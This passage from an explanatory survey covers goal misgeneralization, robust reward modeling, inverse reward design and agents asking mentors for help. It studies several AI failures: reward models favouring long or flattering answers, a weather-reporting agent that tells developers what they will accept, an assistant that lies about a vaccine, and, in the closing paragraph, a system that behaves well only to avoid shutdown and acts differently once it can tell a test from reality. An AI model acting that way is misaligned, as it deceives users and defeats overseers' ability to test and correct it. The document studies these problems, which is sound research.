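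That approach requires a list of proxies. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues instead asked a language model which qualities a good answer should have. They added pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs labeled as ties that differ mainly in other ways. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 points, compared with 0.6 for total-variation reweighting, though the base models were different. Like bird photographs with swapped backgrounds, the new examples contain combinations that the original data lacked, but designers still have to know what the intended goal depends on.

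### An experiment to separate the explanations

Mathematics problems with known answers would make a good test because a program can label each pair correctly. If human raters labeled the pairs and preferred long answers, length would become part of the reward.

In most training pairs, the correct response would also be the longer one. Researchers would set the share of conflicting pairs, in which the correct response is shorter, to 0, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in their mazes. They would compare ordinary training, ordinary training with early stopping, distributionally robust training with a reweighting set, distributionally robust training with a transport ball, and training with added conflicting pairs.

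The test also has to measure separately how well each model can tell which response is correct. Researchers could ask each trained model directly which of two responses is correct, and keep only the conflicting pairs that all the models answer correctly. If a model still favors the longer response in those pairs, lack of skill is probably not the reason. With skill accounted for in this way, the three explanations predict different patterns.

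| Source of the gain | New pairs like those in training | Equal-length pairs on new topics | Conflicting pairs the models can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less overfitting | Improves | May improve | Little change |
| Better skill | May improve | Improves | Little change |
| Better-learned goal | Little change | Little change | Improves |

Early stopping is a further check, because a gain that it reproduces doesn't depend on the worst-case objective. When the share of conflicting pairs is zero, reweighting has none to emphasize, and a penalty on embeddings can't shorten a response. If either method still reduced the preference for length, the cause would have to be the model's inductive biases, not the coverage of the ambiguity set.

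The same design would work for flattery. In most training pairs, the user would suggest a correct answer, so agreeing and being correct would earn the same reward. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model would have to choose between agreeing and correcting the mistake.

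## When the reward leaves the goal undetermined

Correct feedback on every training example does not always determine a goal. If the longer answer is also the more accurate one in every training pair, correct labels are consistent with a preference for either length or accuracy. A reward that is wrong in unusual situations is a separate problem, and worst-case training affects the two problems differently.

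### A wrong reward and a tie between goals

If the reward is wrong, worst-case training favors the wrong goal. For example, if the coin is moved but the original label is kept, stopping at the coin counts as an error, so training favors the agent that goes to the right. Enlarging the ambiguity set can make this worse, because the adversary can then choose from more situations where the feedback is wrong.

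Like ordinary training, a distributionally robust objective cannot choose between goals when the reward is correct but no situation in the set distinguishes them. Two policies with the same loss in every situation have the same worst-case loss and the same largest regret over the set. Enlarging the set can help if it adds a situation that distinguishes the goals and has a correct reward. Without such a situation, the learner's inductive biases determine which policy training produces.

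*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but not whether the sun was shining. An honest agent would report its best guess about the sunshine, while another agent might report whichever answer it predicts the developers would accept. If the developers judge correctly throughout training, both agents can earn the same reward. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

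A larger ambiguity set might even favor an agent that predicts the developers' judgment over an honest one, because it can include situations where the developers would judge wrongly. The reward follows their judgment in those situations, so only the honest agent loses reward.

### What a learner prefers when the reward is silent

Brown and Young illustrate such inductive biases with maze experiments. They trained each agent to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross, so the reward did not determine whether color or shape mattered. Their first analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 trained on one object and 96 went on to train on a second. They tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained on.

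To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score, like a chess rating. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure is an average over the larger collection of 298 agents and excludes near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

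An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross also still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened that feature and taught the agent much less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. Training on an object raises its value to a target T. Let v list the values of all the features, and let φ mark the two features of the training object. After training to convergence, the new values are

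$$v'=v+\frac{T-\phi^{\top}v}{\phi^{\top}K\phi}\,K\phi,$$

where the matrix K describes how much training on one feature changes the value of each feature. The researchers fitted K to their agents' choices. If the object already has value T, training changes nothing, even if most of that value comes from the wrong feature.

The next table applies the formula with their fitted K, setting T to 1 and starting every feature at 0.

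| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent trained only on a red cross mainly values crosses, but an agent trained first on a red diamond and then on the same red cross mainly values red.

This suggests that an adversary should start early, before an agent has learned to go right, but the experiments did not test robust training. The order of training may also matter less than it appears from the table, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, with one run per training history. The preference for shape reflects a known bias of convolutional networks and may not appear in other systems.

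### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also have the agent consider several possible goals and plan cautiously across them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer tests it where there is no lava and writes a reward that ignores lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior in those tests, so the robot should treat the two rewards as equally plausible.

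Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. Let w be the weights of a possible true reward, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behavior that the written reward w̃ produces in training, such as the time spent on grass. The probability of w is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}.$$

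Here P(w) is the prior probability of w, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses good rewards. The term Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards the designer could have written would do under w. Because there is no lava in training, the written reward provides no evidence about the weight on lava, which stays as uncertain as it was in the prior.

The robot draws a sample W of possible rewards from this distribution and picks the route ξ with the best worst case:

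$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w\in W}\ w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A short route takes four steps and crosses one lava tile, while a safe route takes eight steps. The sample contains three reward functions, which assign the lava tile −10, 0 and 10 points.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Worst case |
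|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, across the lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | −4 |
| Eight steps, around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximized the average of the three rewards would cross the lava, because 6 is more than 2. The cautious robot goes around the lava, but it would also go around an unfamiliar tile that held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In the same problem, DRO would vary the situation and keep the reward fixed. If the adversary put lava in the robot's path but the written reward still did not penalize it, training would teach the robot to take the shortcut. Training for the worst case over inputs therefore requires a correct reward, while training for the worst case over goals can work with a wrong one if the sampled rewards include one close to the intended reward.

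However, optimizing for the worst case over goals may not determine what the agent should do. With the coin at position 5, stopping at it and going to the end are equally bad in the worst case, as they were for the pessimistic agent that asked its mentor. Picking one of the two at random guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, but the agent needs more information about the goal to do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish between goals, but those methods would face the same difficulty.

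Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in simulated grids where lava covered 5% of the test environment and never appeared in training. Cautious robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but in the test one sensor's readings for lava resembled those for the target and the other's resembled those for grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. This resembles goal misgeneralization because two features predicted the reward equally well in training but gave conflicting predictions in the test.

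All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into one of the known types, since it could mistake lava for the target. In calculating the worst case, picking the worst reward separately at each step was more reliable than picking one for the whole route, because no single sampled reward then had to capture every danger. The robot also needed a reference point, such as its average behavior in training, because adding a constant to the features can change which route has the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same options.

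The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes a weaker assumption, that designers have a prior over rewards and can approximately update it. Either way, designers need a set of candidate rewards, which a network trained directly to choose actions doesn't provide.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used ACE, a proprietary algorithm, to generate candidate rewards for *CoinRun*. ACE compared images from the original levels with unlabeled images from 50 levels where the coin was in a different place. It produced two candidates, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. One agent trained on the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at an image typical of each candidate and chose the correct reward.

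| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The person's answer was a single bit, and the agent that used it got the coin 6.3 percentage points more often than the agent trained on the average. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare these results with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from lack of skill. The method also needs images in which the candidates disagree, and levels with the coin at the end would provide none.

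### Asking an expert

An agent that recognizes an unfamiliar situation can ask for help while it is acting. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, using an agent trained with the coin at the far right. The agent could ask an expert to choose actions for it. The expert was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places.

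Asking for help when it was unsure of its next action improved the agent's results, even if it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same amount of help, probably because some of those moments came before the coin. Asking when a detector found anomalies in the agent's internal features worked about as well as asking at random.

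To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. One received the raw screen and asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked 6.1% of the time when a coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

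The researchers infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since a controller can fail to use information that the internal state contains, and the original CoinRun agent had a slight tendency to go toward coins. If the inference is right, an agent can't use its own uncertainty to detect that a displaced coin is unusual.

Random asking also did surprisingly well in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments. Controllers trained on the test conditions did better in 15 environments when they saw raw observations than when they saw only the agent's internal state. Most of the tests involved harder or unfamiliar tasks, so they measure how well help makes up for missing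 skill more than how well it corrects a proxy goal.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that asking for help can work in principle even when some mistakes are permanent. Without help, an agent can't safely find out which of two untried actions leads to lasting success and which to disaster. If a mentor demonstrates the right action on request, the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's reward and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking approach zero.

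Their proof uses a distance between situations and assumes that lessons transfer less reliably as the distance grows. In n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall grows like

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

At that rate, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4.2 million times as many in ten. Designers also have to choose the distance well, just as they would a transport cost. If the distance ignores the coin's position, the agent treats a level with a displaced coin as familiar and doesn't ask.

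### What low regret implies about knowledge

An agent that does well under many distribution shifts must know a lot about its environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) make this precise for an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility. They describe the environment as variables linked by cause and effect. A shift is an intervention that changes the values of some variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

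Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift. For almost all environments of this kind, its policy then contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. Each conditional probability P′ in the reconstructed model satisfies

$$|P'(v\mid\text{causes of }v)-P(v\mid\text{causes of }v)|\le\gamma(\delta),$$

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when the regret is small.

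The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a door may be open or locked, and a switch may affect it. The agent bets on the door's state and earns 1 if it is right. We want to find p, the probability that the door is open after we turn the switch on, by watching only the agent's bets. With probability q, we force the door open. Otherwise, we turn the switch on and leave the door alone. The door is then open with probability q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent changes its bet from "locked" to "open" when this probability passes 0.5. If the change comes at q = 0.375, then p is 0.2. Repeating the test with the switch turned off shows whether the switch affects the door.

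The theorem implies that an agent that is robust in this sense must have information about what matters for its task. In the coin game, an agent whose internal state contains nothing about the coin can't reliably get it from every position. So if training against the worst distribution succeeds, it must give the agent information that ordinary training may discard.

An agent's knowledge of how its environment works doesn't determine what it will pursue. Richens and Everitt take the utility as given and exclude shifts that change it. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility defined on the same variables. An agent that understood coins, walls and positions could use the same knowledge to get the coin or to go right. Low regret on the intended goal rules out going right when the coin has moved, but only within the set of shifts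 where the regret is low. Having the relevant evidence may not help either. Shah and colleagues paired an agent with a misleading bot, and the agent kept following the bot even though it could observe its own penalties.

The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which leaves out most games. A 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan extends the result to agents whose actions do affect it. Their 2026 paper, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describes an agent that tracks both the state of its environment and which shift might have occurred. The agent's reward function is fixed in advance, so it is uncertain about the world but not about the goal.

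A related limit applies to inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on how it could act in environments where it has not been observed. These bounds theoretically limit what anyone can predict from behavior alone.

### Inputs the adversary cannot produce

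Suppose a simulator can build coin levels with at most ten positions, but some levels in deployment are longer. One agent gets the coin in every level, while another gets it in levels of up to ten positions and goes right in longer ones. Both have the same loss in every level the simulator can build, so neither a larger radius nor a better search within those levels can distinguish them. The minimax-regret theorem has the same limit, because it covers only shifts among the levels available to the adversary.

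*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that defenses against goal misgeneralization generally rely on finding new inputs on which a system behaves badly. In its version of the scheduling example, the assistant lies about how well a vaccine works so that the user will keep meeting friends in restaurants. To catch this before 2020, an adversary would have had to generate a scenario with a pandemic, a vaccine and a user who no longer wanted to eat out.

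Some situations are hard to produce even when designers can describe them. For example, a system might behave well only to avoid being shut down. To expose it, designers would need a convincing simulation in which its overseers had lost control. If the system could distinguish the simulation from a real loss of control, it could behave well in the simulation and differently in reality without affecting its training loss.
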